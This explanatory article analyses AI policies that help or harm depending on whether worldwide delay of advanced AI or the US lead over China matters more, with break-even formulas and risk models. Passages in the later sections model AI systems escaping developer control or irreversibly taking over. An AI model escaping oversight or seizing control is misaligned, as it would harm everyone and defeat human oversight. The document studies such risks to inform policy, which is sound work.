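# AI policies that help or harm depending on whether total speed or relative lead matters more

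## What does it mean for a policy to change sign between speed and lead?

Governments influence the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through visas for researchers, export rules for chips, safety regulation and public money. Many of these policies affect both how soon very capable AI arrives anywhere in the world and how far the first country to get there is ahead of the next. Some people who worry about advanced AI mostly want it to arrive later, while others care mostly about which country is ahead and by how much. The two groups agree on some policies but reach opposite verdicts on others, even when they expect exactly the same effects.

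When the United States admits a Chinese AI researcher, it gains a skilled person and China loses one, so the American lead grows a little, and the gain tends to last. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had worked at American institutions in 2019. It found that 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had left for other countries.

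The same researcher probably also gets more done in America. *High-Skilled Immigration and International Students Are Good for the U.S.*, an essay from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argues that American technology hubs concentrate talent and that people innovate faster where they can easily find each other. If talented people stayed away, it argues, new hubs would take time to mature and AI progress worldwide would suffer. The essay sees this as a reason to let people in, but a reader who wants advanced AI to come later could accept the same argument as a reason to keep them out. What holds for cities in general plausibly holds for AI researchers too, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Admission may therefore widen the American lead and also bring advanced AI sooner, and whether that is a good trade depends on how much one values a month of lead compared with a month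 of delay.

### The terms

*Total speed* is how soon the first bloc reaches a given level of AI capability, whichever bloc that is. The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given date. The *leader* is the bloc ahead at the frontier, and the *follower* is the bloc behind it. At present, the leader is the United States with its allies, and the follower is China. The *lead* is the number of months between the leader and the follower reaching the same level of capability.

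*Compute* means the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI models. A bloc with more compute can usually train better models sooner, so people often express a compute advantage as a lead in time. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the United States has ten times China's compute and estimates that this advantage is worth about one to two years. *Diffusion*, the progress a follower gets from the leader's ideas, publications, models or staff rather than its own research, shrinks a lead. The same essay says that most advances in training methods by one country soon reach the other, through ordinary spread or theft, so it treats compute as the main source of the American lead.

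A policy has a *sign flip* if it is good under one weighting of speed and lead and bad under the other. Admitting the researcher has one. A proposal meant to avoid this problem also has one, though less obviously. The idea is to persuade countries other than the United States and Britain to take more Chinese scientists, which would slow China without speeding up America. But a participant in an online debate about immigration policy, who had worked on the idea, noticed that Canada or Switzerland might also attract people who would otherwise have moved to the United States. The commenter concluded that whether the plan was good depended partly on whether overall timelines (the dates at which advanced AI arrives) or the gap between the West and China mattered more, "as is often the case". The commenter thought that opinion had lately moved towards timelines, because Western progress had been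 very fast while export controls and China's own regulation were probably holding China back.

### Caution and competition

The disagreement predates most of the policies in dispute. Holden Karnofsky's *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021) set out two ways of thinking about AI that could automate scientific and technological progress. At the time, Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk.

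In what he calls the "caution" frame, outcomes depend on how and when people build such a system, and the worst come from building it too fast or too recklessly. He ranks misaligned AI lowest, where AI systems pursue their own objectives at humanity's expense. Next lowest is a world in which several powers already have the technology and scramble to outgrow or attack one another. Better outcomes need negotiation, and the best needs enough coordination for everyone to put off irreversible steps and think. Someone in this frame will want to build trust between the major powers, discourage governments and investors from putting large sums into AI research, and get AI companies to think hard before they publish or scale up their work.

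The "competition" frame is about who develops AI first. If one country does, its government could make many of the crucial decisions about what follows, so it might matter a great deal whether that government is authoritarian, understands the risks, or would use AI to entrench its own power. Someone who takes this view may push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up a company whose leaders seem likely to decide wisely.

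Karnofsky's "who" covers companies as well as governments, and companies also have leads over one another. A rule that held back one American company might just let another pass it, with little effect on when advanced AI first arrives or on China's position. From here on, "lead" means the lead between blocs of countries.

The caution and competition frames cover more than speed and lead. Caution includes diplomacy that might not delay anything, and someone in the competition frame could care a great deal about who arrives first but very little about whether the lead is three months or nine. Still, the frames conflict mostly over speed and lead. Karnofsky wrote that actions that seem important to people in one frame "often look actively harmful to people in the ...". His main example is haste, which people in the competition frame often favour and people in the caution frame want above all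 to avoid.

Karnofsky feared that people would overrate competition by default. He thought they get more excited about helping the good side win than about avoiding an impersonal disaster that hurts everybody, and are too confident about which side is the good one. Speeding up a favoured country or company is also more lucrative and fun than restraint. And falling behind a frightening rival is easier to picture than misaligned AI, which sounds like science fiction. His later essay, *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, describes how the mistake spreads. Someone tries to convince a friend that AI could be very powerful and that building it in a hurry is dangerous. The friend takes in only the first half, which is easier to grasp, and tries to make sure the right people build it first. Karnofsky said he had seen this happen in several significant cases, and he worried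 most about national security circles.

Policymakers in Washington have since heard the competition frame often. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 to tell him that America had to win the "AI War". In Transformer's account, the race story benefits the companies that tell it, which fits Karnofsky's point about lucrative conclusions. That doesn't settle how much weight the competition frame deserves, since it could be right even if it is popular for bad reasons. Karnofsky himself put serious weight on both frames and was unsure which mattered more.

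Much of his uncertainty came down to how hard it is to build AI that reliably does what people intend. If it is very hard, extra time is valuable and the caution frame should dominate. If it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI first will probably be able to use it effectively, so it matters more who that is. He cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that AI failing to do what people intend would drastically worsen the future below 5% and others put it above 95%, so they will also disagree about how valuable a delay is.

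The 2021 essay includes the caveat that someone may hold the caution frame and still want haste now, so that one country gets a clear enough lead to slow down later and take its time over safety. Building that lead brings AI sooner, but the leader can use it to delay when the systems are more dangerous and delay is more valuable. The plan fails if the leader never slows down. In immigration policy, for example, a writer under the name ben.smith proposed in September 2024 pairing export controls with immigration reform, and the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, files the proposal under *Slowing down AI*. The reasoning is that more visas for foreign AI talent would help keep frontier development inside the United States, which could then slow it down alone.

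### Four kinds of policy

It helps to ask whom a policy slows down. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, attacked the American government for scrapping the "AI diffusion rule", a regulation from the Biden administration on the sale of AI chips abroad. ("Diffusion" in the rule's name means the spread of American chips and AI products to other countries.) He complained that Washington was throwing away its advantages: it was steering chips to unreliable partners, scaring off talented immigrants and cutting support for the nuclear power that data centres need. A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replied that the United States "shooting itself in the foot" over AI was good, or at least that some of the ways of doing it were, and sorted them into four:

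- policies that speed up others without slowing the United States, such as OpenAI publishing its models;
- policies that slow the United States and speed up others, such as discouraging immigration or selling off chips;
- policies that slow only the United States, such as botching the construction of nuclear plants;
- policies that slow everyone.

Suppose that with no new policy, the leader reaches some level of capability in month 24 and the follower in month 33, a lead of nine months. Each policy in the table shifts by three months the date when a bloc reaches that level. The last row shows the opposite of discouraging immigration, as in the case of the admitted researcher, but with an effect far larger than one person could have.

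| Policy | First arrival | Lead | If only delay counts | If only lead counts | Sign flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds the follower only | month 24 | 6 months | neutral | bad | no |
| Slows the leader, speeds the follower | month 27 | 3 months | good | bad | yes |
| Slows the leader only | month 27 | 6 months | good | bad | yes |
| Slows everyone equally | month 27 | 9 months | good | neutral | no |
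| Speeds the leader, slows the follower | month 21 | 15 months | bad | good | yes |

A policy changes sign only if it moves the leader's own date, which sets total speed, and also moves the lead in the unwelcome direction. A policy that slows everyone equally doesn't change the lead, so someone who cares only about the lead has no reason to object to it. If it slows the leader more than the follower, the lead shrinks and the policy does change sign.

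The table also rests on the assumption that a wider lead is good. For anyone who thinks a wide American lead is itself dangerous, the fifth column reverses and every flip in the table disappears. The dilemma exists only for people who see some value in both delay and the present leader staying ahead.

Ruthenis firmly favored delay, and called slowing the United States alone, or slowing everyone, "great", at least as far as AI progress went. Ruthenis considered speeding up others for nothing in return obviously bad. The table lists this as neutral for delay, but a closer rival might push the leader to hurry, and then the first arrival would come sooner too. Ruthenis called slowing America while speeding up others "potentially good", arguing that other countries would make worse use of the people and chips, or wouldn't use them to pursue human-level AI at all. On this account, China prefers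 to follow quickly and doesn't want to race unless American companies provoke it. Another commenter, sanxiyn, agreed that innovation was unpopular in China but pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose founder had set out to overcome that reluctance.

The dispute matters because slowing only the leader can't delay the first arrival by more than the leader's lead. In the example, a policy that held the leader back by twelve months would delay the first arrival by only nine, because the follower would get there first, in month 33. If the policy also sped the follower up by three months, the delay would shrink to six. Ruthenis's preference is safest where the lead is long or the follower isn't really trying.

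Ruthenis also came close to saying how much delay would justify giving up a lead. In Ruthenis's view, three more years before human-level AI would be worth more than the chance that American companies, being more safety-conscious, would handle it better. Ruthenis had more respect for the argument that keeping chips, energy and talent in Western hands would make a later ban on such research easier to enforce, but would still give that up for a few extra years. Someone else could accept the same facts and find three years too little, or three months enough. Such differences become explicit when each person states a break-even rate. This is the number of months of delay that one month of lead must be worth for a policy to come out neutral.

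Some policies don't change sign. A rule that slows only the follower widens the lead without changing when the first arrival happens, so it is good if lead matters more and neutral if total speed does. This explains why Mowshowitz's post urges the government at least to try to win a race that he would prefer nobody to run. The commenter orthonormal said that Mowshowitz believes nobody should build superintelligence soon, but was writing for people who want America to build it before China does. Chip rules that make it harder for China to catch up follow from either belief. Another commenter, Richard Ngo, asked whether telling a government to win the race properly wasn't the opposite of what would promote international cooperation. Neither column of the table includes harm to cooperation, which even a policy that doesn't change sign can cause.

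Diffusion can move a policy from one row to another. Suppose the follower does no research of its own and copies everything nine months late. A policy that slows the leader by three months then slows the follower by three months as well. The lead stays the same, so the policy's sign no longer flips between speed and lead. If only half of the leader's delay passes through, the follower arrives in month 34.5 and the lead falls from nine months to seven and a half, instead of to six. Similarly, when new immigrants speed up American research, some of their discoveries reach China, so the lead widens by less than the number of added researchers would suggest. Two people who value speed and lead in the same way can therefore disagree about a policy's sign because one thinks China mostly copies and the other thinks it doesn't.

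## How do you find the point at which a policy changes sign?

Most people care about both delay and lead and would give up some of one for enough of the other, so they need to know how much of each a policy gains or loses.

Call the month in which the leader reaches some level of AI capability $T_A$, and the month in which the follower reaches it $T_B$. The lead is $L = T_B - T_A$. A policy shifts the two dates by $\Delta T_A$ and $\Delta T_B$, with a plus sign for later and a minus sign for sooner. The lead therefore changes by

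$$\Delta L = \Delta T_B - \Delta T_A.$$

Let $r$ be the number of months of worldwide delay that somebody thinks is as good as one extra month of lead. Someone with an $r$ of 0.1 would give up at most three days of delay for a month of lead, and someone with an $r$ of 3 would give up three months. Karnofsky's caution frame, in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, roughly corresponds to a low $r$ and his competition frame to a high one. For a person with a given $r$, the policy is worth

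$$V = \Delta T_A + r\,\Delta L,$$

measured in months of delay. It is good if $V$ is positive and bad if $V$ is negative. Setting $V$ to zero gives the break-even rate:

$$r^{*} = -\frac{\Delta T_A}{\Delta L}.$$

$r$ describes a person and $r^{*}$ describes a policy. The break-even rate $r^{*}$ is positive only if $\Delta T_A$ and $\Delta L$ have opposite signs, meaning that the policy increases either delay or lead and reduces the other. If it increases delay and reduces lead, people whose $r$ is below $r^{*}$ should support it. If it increases lead and reduces delay, people whose $r$ is above $r^{*}$ should support it. When both terms have the same sign, everyone who values both delay and lead reaches the same verdict. The formula covers only timing. A safety rule might also make AI less dangerous whenever it arrives, and that benefit would be additional.

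### Six invented policies

The numbers in this table are made up to show the arithmetic. All the shifts are in months.

| Policy | Leader's date | Follower's date | Lead | Break-even rate | Value if r = 0.2 | Value if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers move to the leader | −0.5 | +1.5 | +2 | 0.25 | −0.1 | +3.5 |
| Leader regulates, follower unaffected | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.8 | −1 |
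| Leader regulates, follower slows because it copies | +1 | +0.6 | −0.4 | 2.5 | +0.92 | +0.2 |
| Export controls free chips for the leader | −0.2 | +2 | +2.2 | 0.09 | +0.24 | +4.2 |
| Leader publishes its models' weights | −0.1 | −1 | −0.9 | none: always bad | −0.28 | −1.9 |
| Both blocs pause | +6 | +6 | 0 | none: always good | +6 | +6 |

In the first row, researchers leave the follower for the leader. The leader arrives half a month sooner and the follower a month and a half later, so the move gives up half a month of delay and adds two months of lead. Anyone willing to give up more than a quarter of a month of delay for each month of lead should welcome it.

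The export controls involve a similar trade-off but give up much less delay. The leader gets some chips that would otherwise have gone abroad, which brings the first arrival forward by about six days, while the follower loses two months. Only someone who cares almost exclusively about total speed would object. Publishing weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run a model, is bad at every $r$ in this example. The follower gains a month, and the leader also gains a little because it can use outsiders' improvements. A pause by both blocs leaves the lead unchanged and delays the first arrival by six months.

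For regulation, it helps to write the formula in terms of the two dates:

$$V = (1-r)\,\Delta T_A + r\,\Delta T_B.$$

When $r$ is 1, only the follower's date matters. When $r$ is above 1, slowing the leader is a loss unless the follower slows down too. A rule that slows only the leader therefore has a break-even rate of 1, however strict it is.

The break-even rate rises if the follower copies the leader, because delaying the leader then also delays the follower. If a fraction $p$ of the leader's delay passes through to the follower, each month of delay shrinks the lead by only $1-p$ months, and the break-even rate is $1/(1-p)$. This rate is 2 if half the delay passes through, 2.5 at 60% and 10 at 90%.

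*How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies partly on this effect. If American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have less worth stealing, and the American models whose outputs they train on (a practice called distillation) would be weaker. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of rough notes on how a careful AI company should act, describes an extreme case in which American security is bad and China's progress comes mostly from leaked models and algorithms, so an early slowdown is "basically free".

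*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that each month makes some progress of its own and also closes a fixed share of the capability gap through diffusion. When the leader slows down, the gap narrows, less knowledge diffuses, and the follower slows down as well. If the follower is six months behind but would need a year to catch up with a leader that stopped completely, diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress in the simplest version of the model.

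If the leader halves its speed over a stretch that would have taken twelve months, it finishes twelve months late, but its lead falls only from six months to about 4.6, so the break-even rate is nearly 9. Gan doesn't work out this case, but it follows from the equations. The result assumes that the follower's own research stays at the same speed. If the follower's compute keeps growing, the leader's slowdown delays the follower less, and the leader loses more of its lead.

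Policies can also offset each other's harms. Regulation that leaves the follower unaffected changes sign at $r = 1$, and the export controls change sign at $r = 0.09$. Together they delay the leader by 0.8 months and the follower by two, so the lead grows by 1.2 months. The package is good at every $r$, even though some people would oppose each policy on its own. Someone who rejects one policy because of its effect on speed or lead should therefore look for a second policy that could offset that effect.

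### When the follower arrives first

The formula assumes that the leader stays ahead. Suppose the leader would arrive in month 24 and the follower in month 30, but a strict rule delays the leader by eight months and the follower by one. The follower now arrives first, in month 31, and the leader arrives in month 32, so a six-month lead becomes a one-month deficit. The formula gives a delay of eight months, but the first arrival is only seven months later than it would have been.

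Using the earlier of the two dates, $\min(T_A, T_B)$, in place of the leader's date corrects this. In this example, the correction lowers the break-even rate only from 1.14 to 1. If the rule instead delayed the leader by twenty months and the follower still by one, the first arrival would stay at month 31, but the lead would fall to minus thirteen months. The uncorrected formula would then give a break-even rate of 1.05 and the corrected one 0.37, so someone with an $r$ of 0.5 who used the uncorrected formula would wrongly support the rule.

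Even the corrected version gives the month in which the leader loses first place the same weight as any other month of lead. Many people in the competition frame would consider that month far more important.

How far the leader can slow down before this happens again depends on diffusion. In Gan's simple model, the leader stays ahead permanently if it moves at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. If it goes slower than that, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader finishes first. In Gan's main scenario, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed when both have equally capable models at the same date. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so the leader could stay ahead while spending less than 1% of its compute on improving its models, compared with 50% at full speed. In a version where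 the leader spends 0.5% on improving its models and 25% on safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

Those numbers, which make overtaking look unlikely, depend on assumptions about how far behind the follower is and how long it would take to catch up. Nobody has measured the diffusion share directly. A follower that stayed six months behind without any diffusion would need about 71% of the leader's research capacity, and a leader facing that rival could slow down very little.

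### Why one month of lead may be worth more than another

A single $r$ implies that the tenth month of lead is worth as much as the first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It models two countries in a contest where, if both hold back, the one in front wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is its advantage in capability and $\sigma$ is technological uncertainty. When $\sigma$ is small, even a slight advantage nearly decides the race. For example, if the advantage is measured in months and $\sigma$ is 3, the chance of winning is 50% with no lead, 73% with a lead of three months, 88% with six, 95% with nine and 98% with twelve. The first three months add 23 percentage points, while the last three add only 3. A policy that adds three months of lead is therefore worth much more to a country in a close race than to one already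 well ahead.

But a long lead could be useful for more than winning. In May 2026, the AI company Anthropic argued that action against chip smuggling and distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and that a lead this large by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". It also said such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. If some benefits appear only once the lead is long enough, $r$ could first rise and then fall as the lead grows. For a policy that shifts dates by a few weeks, one value of $r$ near the present lead is good enough. For a policy that shifts them by much more, it is safer to value each month of lead separately.

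The leader can also turn lead into delay later, so $r$ depends on what people expect it to do. Suppose someone doesn't care which country is ahead, but expects the leader to use half of any extra lead for a pause when the systems are most dangerous, and thinks a month of delay then is worth three months now. For her, a month of lead is worth $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ months of delay now, so she should welcome the researchers in the table and oppose a rule today that slows only the leader. If she stops believing that the leader will ever pause, her $r$ falls to zero and both conclusions reverse, even though her values haven't changed. She has to avoid counting the same month twice, because lead that the leader uses for a pause no longer keeps it ahead.

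The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A month of lead might therefore allow more than a month of pause. A rule today can also use up lead that a better rule might need later. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a forum post listing the questions such disputes depend on, includes this concern.

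The AI Futures Project thinks late delay may well be more valuable than early delay, because haste is riskier when the systems are more capable, and because those systems could help with safety research during the extra time. But in Gan's simulations, late delay can raise the risk of catastrophe if the follower keeps racing. The simulations cover the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With both countries at full speed, the chance of catastrophe during this period is 80%. Capping the leader's monthly risk raises it to 97%, and requiring the leader to do its research with older models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader late in the period, so the follower draws close when its own systems are very dangerous. A rule that spreads the delay out, by limiting capability research to 5% of the leader's compute and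 reserving 25% for safety, lowers the chance to 41%.

Gan chose the numbers for illustration, and the results also depend on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If each country's risk instead continues until that country finishes, the chance of catastrophe is 99% under the race, 99% under the risk cap and 97% under the older-models rule. The cap and the older-models rule then no longer do harm, but the third, better rule also loses most of its benefit, with a risk of 86%. Two policies that shift the arrival dates similarly can therefore differ greatly in risk, depending on when the delay occurs and what happens after the first arrival.

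### Disagreements about values and about effects

People who disagree about a policy may have different values of $r$ or expect different effects. Suppose Ana has an $r$ of 2 and expects a month of American regulation to leave China unaffected, while Ben has an $r$ of 0.5 and expects it to slow China down by 0.6 months. The regulation is worth −1 to Ana and +0.8 to Ben, so she opposes it and he supports it.

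Ana and Ben can find out why they disagree by swapping forecasts. With Ben's forecast, the regulation is worth +0.2 to Ana, so she supports it too, even though she values lead four times as highly as he does. With Ana's forecast, it is worth +0.5 to Ben, so he still supports it. Their different values therefore lead them to disagree about the regulation only if Ana is right about China.

In cases like this, the facts can easily matter more than the values. The break-even rate for regulation rises from 1 to 10 as the share of American delay that passes through to China rises from zero to 90%. There might also be no break-even rate. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so if they race ahead, China might obtain superhuman AI soon after they build it. Slowing down while quickly improving security could leave the United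 States with a longer lead at that stage. If a month of American delay also delayed China by a month and a half, it would be good at every $r$, so there would be no rate at which the policy changes sign.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls the effect of safety rules on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain". When the change in lead is close to zero, a small difference in the estimate can greatly change the break-even rate without making the decision any harder. If a rule that delays America by a month delays China by 0.95 months, the rate is 20. If it delays China by 1.05 months, there is no break-even rate because the rule is always good. Anybody with an $r$ below 20 should support the rule in both cases. However, a rule might hardly affect the race because it hardly slows anyone, and then the ratio of the delay to the change in lead could be almost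 anything.

Someone unsure of a policy's effects can average the possible shifts in each of the two dates, weighted by their probability, and put the averages into the formula, as long as the leader stays ahead and $r$ is the same in every case. If Ana thought her forecast and Ben's were equally likely, she would expect China to slow by 0.3 months. The lead would then shrink by 0.7 months, and the break-even rate would be 1.43. Averaging the two break-even rates instead would give 1.75, which is too high.

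Even $r$ depends only partly on a person's values. In the contest model, the value of a month of lead depends on how much better winning is than losing and on how much an extra month raises the chance of winning. Two people who care equally about winning will set $r$ differently if one thinks a small lead is decisive and the other thinks luck matters more.

*Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* separates how much a rule would slow the United States relative to China from how bad that would be. Many of the questions about how bad it would be are factual: how far behind China is, how committed it is to frontier AI, how much safer the leading American companies are than the Chinese ones, and whether Washington would drop the rule if its lead shrank. How much worse it would be for China to control powerful AI is closer to a question of values, and the post ranks it below safety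 in importance. The post tentatively concludes that the American government should avoid slowing its leading companies much. That conclusion would change if foreign companies turned out to be further behind than they seemed, or if American companies turned out to be less safe by comparison.

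## Why might the world's total speed matter most?

Suppose the main danger of advanced AI is that its developers lose control of it. A system that escaped from an American or a Chinese company would threaten people in Beijing as much as people in Boston. How long everyone had to prepare before such a system existed anywhere would then matter much more than which country had been ahead.

If AI development slowed down, safety researchers could use the extra time to learn how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to test whether they do. Governments could train people to inspect AI companies. The time may be most useful to diplomats. The AI Futures Project expects American restraint alone to delay AI development by about a year at most, but thinks an international agreement could delay it by years, potentially decades. Such an agreement also takes longer to set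 up, because governments have to settle details such as who the auditors will be. A delay of a few months could therefore lead to a much longer one if it gave negotiators time to finish.

The commenter Thane Ruthenis preferred gaining about three more years before human-level AI to keeping American companies ahead. Ruthenis dismissed as "fringe possibilities" the hopes that those companies would handle the technology better or be easier to reform. Ruthenis also thought the companies would stop racing if they expected to lose, though a company that sees a rival catching up might instead hurry and take less care.

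If the American lead is eight months and would vanish entirely, Ruthenis's 36 months of delay would be a good trade for anyone who values a month of lead at less than four and a half months of delay. That includes many people who care more about lead than about delay.

The case for delay assumes that people will make AI safer in the extra time. If they don't, delay can add danger.

### State risk and step risk

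The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *State risk* builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, for example during each month that a powerful AI system is running. *Step risk* comes from an advance, such as training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk", according to Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021).

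Suppose a company's present system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month, and moving to the next system carries a one-off chance of 10%. If the company moves after six months, the present system will have had about a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it waits a year, that chance rises to about 11%. The extra six months reduce the total risk only if safety research lowers the risk of the move from 10% to about 4% or less.

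### A model of the dangerous period

The economist Li Gan put both risks into the takeoff model that also underlies the two-country simulations described earlier. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows a single developer without a rival over the same period, from the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, $F$, runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second, and grows at the rate

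$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\sqrt{xK}.$$

$K$ is the developer's compute, which doubles every six months, and $x$ is the share it uses for capability research. The factor $\phi(F)$ reflects how much AI helps with AI research, and rises tenfold over the period. At full speed, the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Progress accelerates sharply, so the second half of the capability range takes only the last three months.

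Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, $S$, that makes every later system less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe per month, or hazard, is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}.$$

Here $h(F)$ is the state risk of running a system with capability $F$. The second term is the step risk, which depends on how much capability the developer gains that month. If the hazard over the whole period sums to $H$, the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$.

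Gan took the main numbers from a scenario that the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example". At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Regulation based on outside risk assessments cuts the chance to about 40%. Gan treated that regulation as a twelve-month pause at the start and calculated that, for the pause to have this effect, each month of ordinary safety work must remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

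The usefulness of extra time is therefore an input to the model. The AI Futures Project's 40% was a guess about a whole system of regulation, including safer designs and better monitoring, and Gan credited all of it to a pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. The model is better for working out what follows from a given belief about this. A lot also depends on how the developer uses the delay. In every row of the table below except the first, the period ends twelve months late. The 47% comes from a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026).

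| What the developer does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% |
| Slows research throughout, keeps 5% of compute on safety | 47% |
| Pauses at the start, keeps 5% on safety | 40% |
| Pauses at the start, moves research compute to safety | 15% |
| Pauses at the start with all compute on safety, then keeps 87.5% there | 2% |

The last option leaves customers with no service for 30 months.

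### What a month is worth

The *value of a month* in Gan's model is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard, $H$. For a short pause it is

$$v = mA - w,$$

where $m$ is the safety knowledge gained per month, $A$ is the hazard still to come, and $w$ is the monthly hazard of standing still with the present system. At the start of the period, ordinary safety work gives $0.086 \times 1.386 - 0.002$, or about 0.117. A one-month pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

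The value of delay falls as capability rises and turns negative in month 15.9. By then the developer is running a very dangerous system, and little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce. Moving research compute into safety during the pause keeps the value positive until month 16.7. If all the compute goes to customers instead, delay starts to add risk in month 14.8.

Delay also adds risk if safety research achieves little. In the extreme case where it achieves nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer with each dangerous system. Requiring the developer to do research with older models raises the chance by 16.8 points, because this slows development most towards the end. In Gan's calculations, a fast takeoff also makes a month of slower research less valuable. When the period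 is nine months instead of 18, the value of that month at full speed falls from roughly 0.083 to 0.046, because each month spent near a given capability level is more dangerous.

The warning against late delay depends on the assumption that the danger ends when the developer reaches the final milestone. Gan makes this assumption because an AI still under control at that stage might help make its successors safe. The assumption is hard to accept without knowing what the developer does with its new AI. If danger continues afterwards, Gan finds that late delay can be worthwhile, because the knowledge gained also protects everyone during that later period.

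If the calibration is roughly right, the best delay is long. Gan estimates that three competing companies would finish in 18 months, and that a common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint profits, would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe to 6%. Gan leaves out everyone else's losses from a catastrophe, which would favour a longer delay, and customers' losses from waiting, which would favour a shorter one. Unlike in the two-country simulations, Gan also assumes here that nobody outside the limit is racing.

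### Stockpiled compute

A year-long pause in AI development can delay the finish by much less than a year, because chip factories keep running during the pause. In Gan's model, a developer that pauses for twelve months ends up with four times as much compute as before. If it then goes back to using half of its compute for capability research, it finishes in about month 23 instead of month 18. Halving the research share from the start causes a similar delay, to month 22.1.

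The rush after a pause might also be dangerous. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, because chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause and AI would advance explosively when it ended. The AI Futures Project worries that the same could happen if an international agreement collapsed.

In Gan's model, the rush to catch up after a pause can reduce risk. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the developer later spends less time with its most dangerous systems. Pauses that start after month 12.8 raise the chance of catastrophe. But Gan assumes that step risk is proportional to speed, so gaining the same capability in half the time carries the same step risk. People who worry about stockpiles have good reason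 to doubt this, because a developer going twice as fast has less time to notice a warning sign and respond before the next advance. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk if step risk rises more than proportionally with speed.

A better reply is to limit research after the pause as well. With four times the compute, the developer needs only 12.5% of it to follow its original path exactly a year late, and it can use the rest for safety or customers. This preserves the full delay, but governments would have to enforce the limit on everyone with a large stockpile throughout the dangerous period. A short pause with no plan for what comes next gives much less reason to expect a later first arrival.

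### People who die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom argues that aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so not building it isn't safe either. He compares building it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In Bostrom's simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is how long they could expect to live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability $x$ of killing everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when $(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$, that is, when $x$ is below 97%. This only compares launching now with never launching. Most people who want delay want something in between, and he then asks how long it is worth waiting.

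Suppose the initial risk is $p_0$ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate $s$ per year. With a yearly death rate of $m_0 = 1/40$ before launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ after a success, the best waiting time is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+s)}{m_0-m_1}.$$

If the logarithm is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months, but with an initial risk of 5% it is zero. Very slow safety progress also favours an early launch, since waiting then barely lowers the risk. In most of Bostrom's cases, the best wait is at most a few years.

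Gan's numbers imply a wait in that range. If the initial risk is 75% and falls by 8.3% a month, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 3.4 years, after which the risk is just over 2%. So someone who cares only about people alive today, and wants them to live as long as possible, could still want roughly the same delay as Ruthenis.

The table below makes the same comparison for a single month. The second column uses Gan's estimate of safety progress, scaled to three levels of risk at full speed. The third shows how much a month's delay must reduce the risk to offset the deaths in Bostrom's simple model.

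| Risk without delay | Reduction from the first month | Reduction needed to offset deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.0 points | 0.05 points |
| 25% | 1.8 points | 0.15 points |
| 5% | 0.4 points | 0.19 points |

If the risk is 75%, the benefit of delay is about sixty times the harm. If it is 5%, which is close to the median answers in surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the benefit is only twice the harm, and the two would be about equal if safety research were half as productive. The deaths are therefore a serious objection to delay for someone who thinks the risk is low or that safety research is slow, but a very weak one for someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's example.

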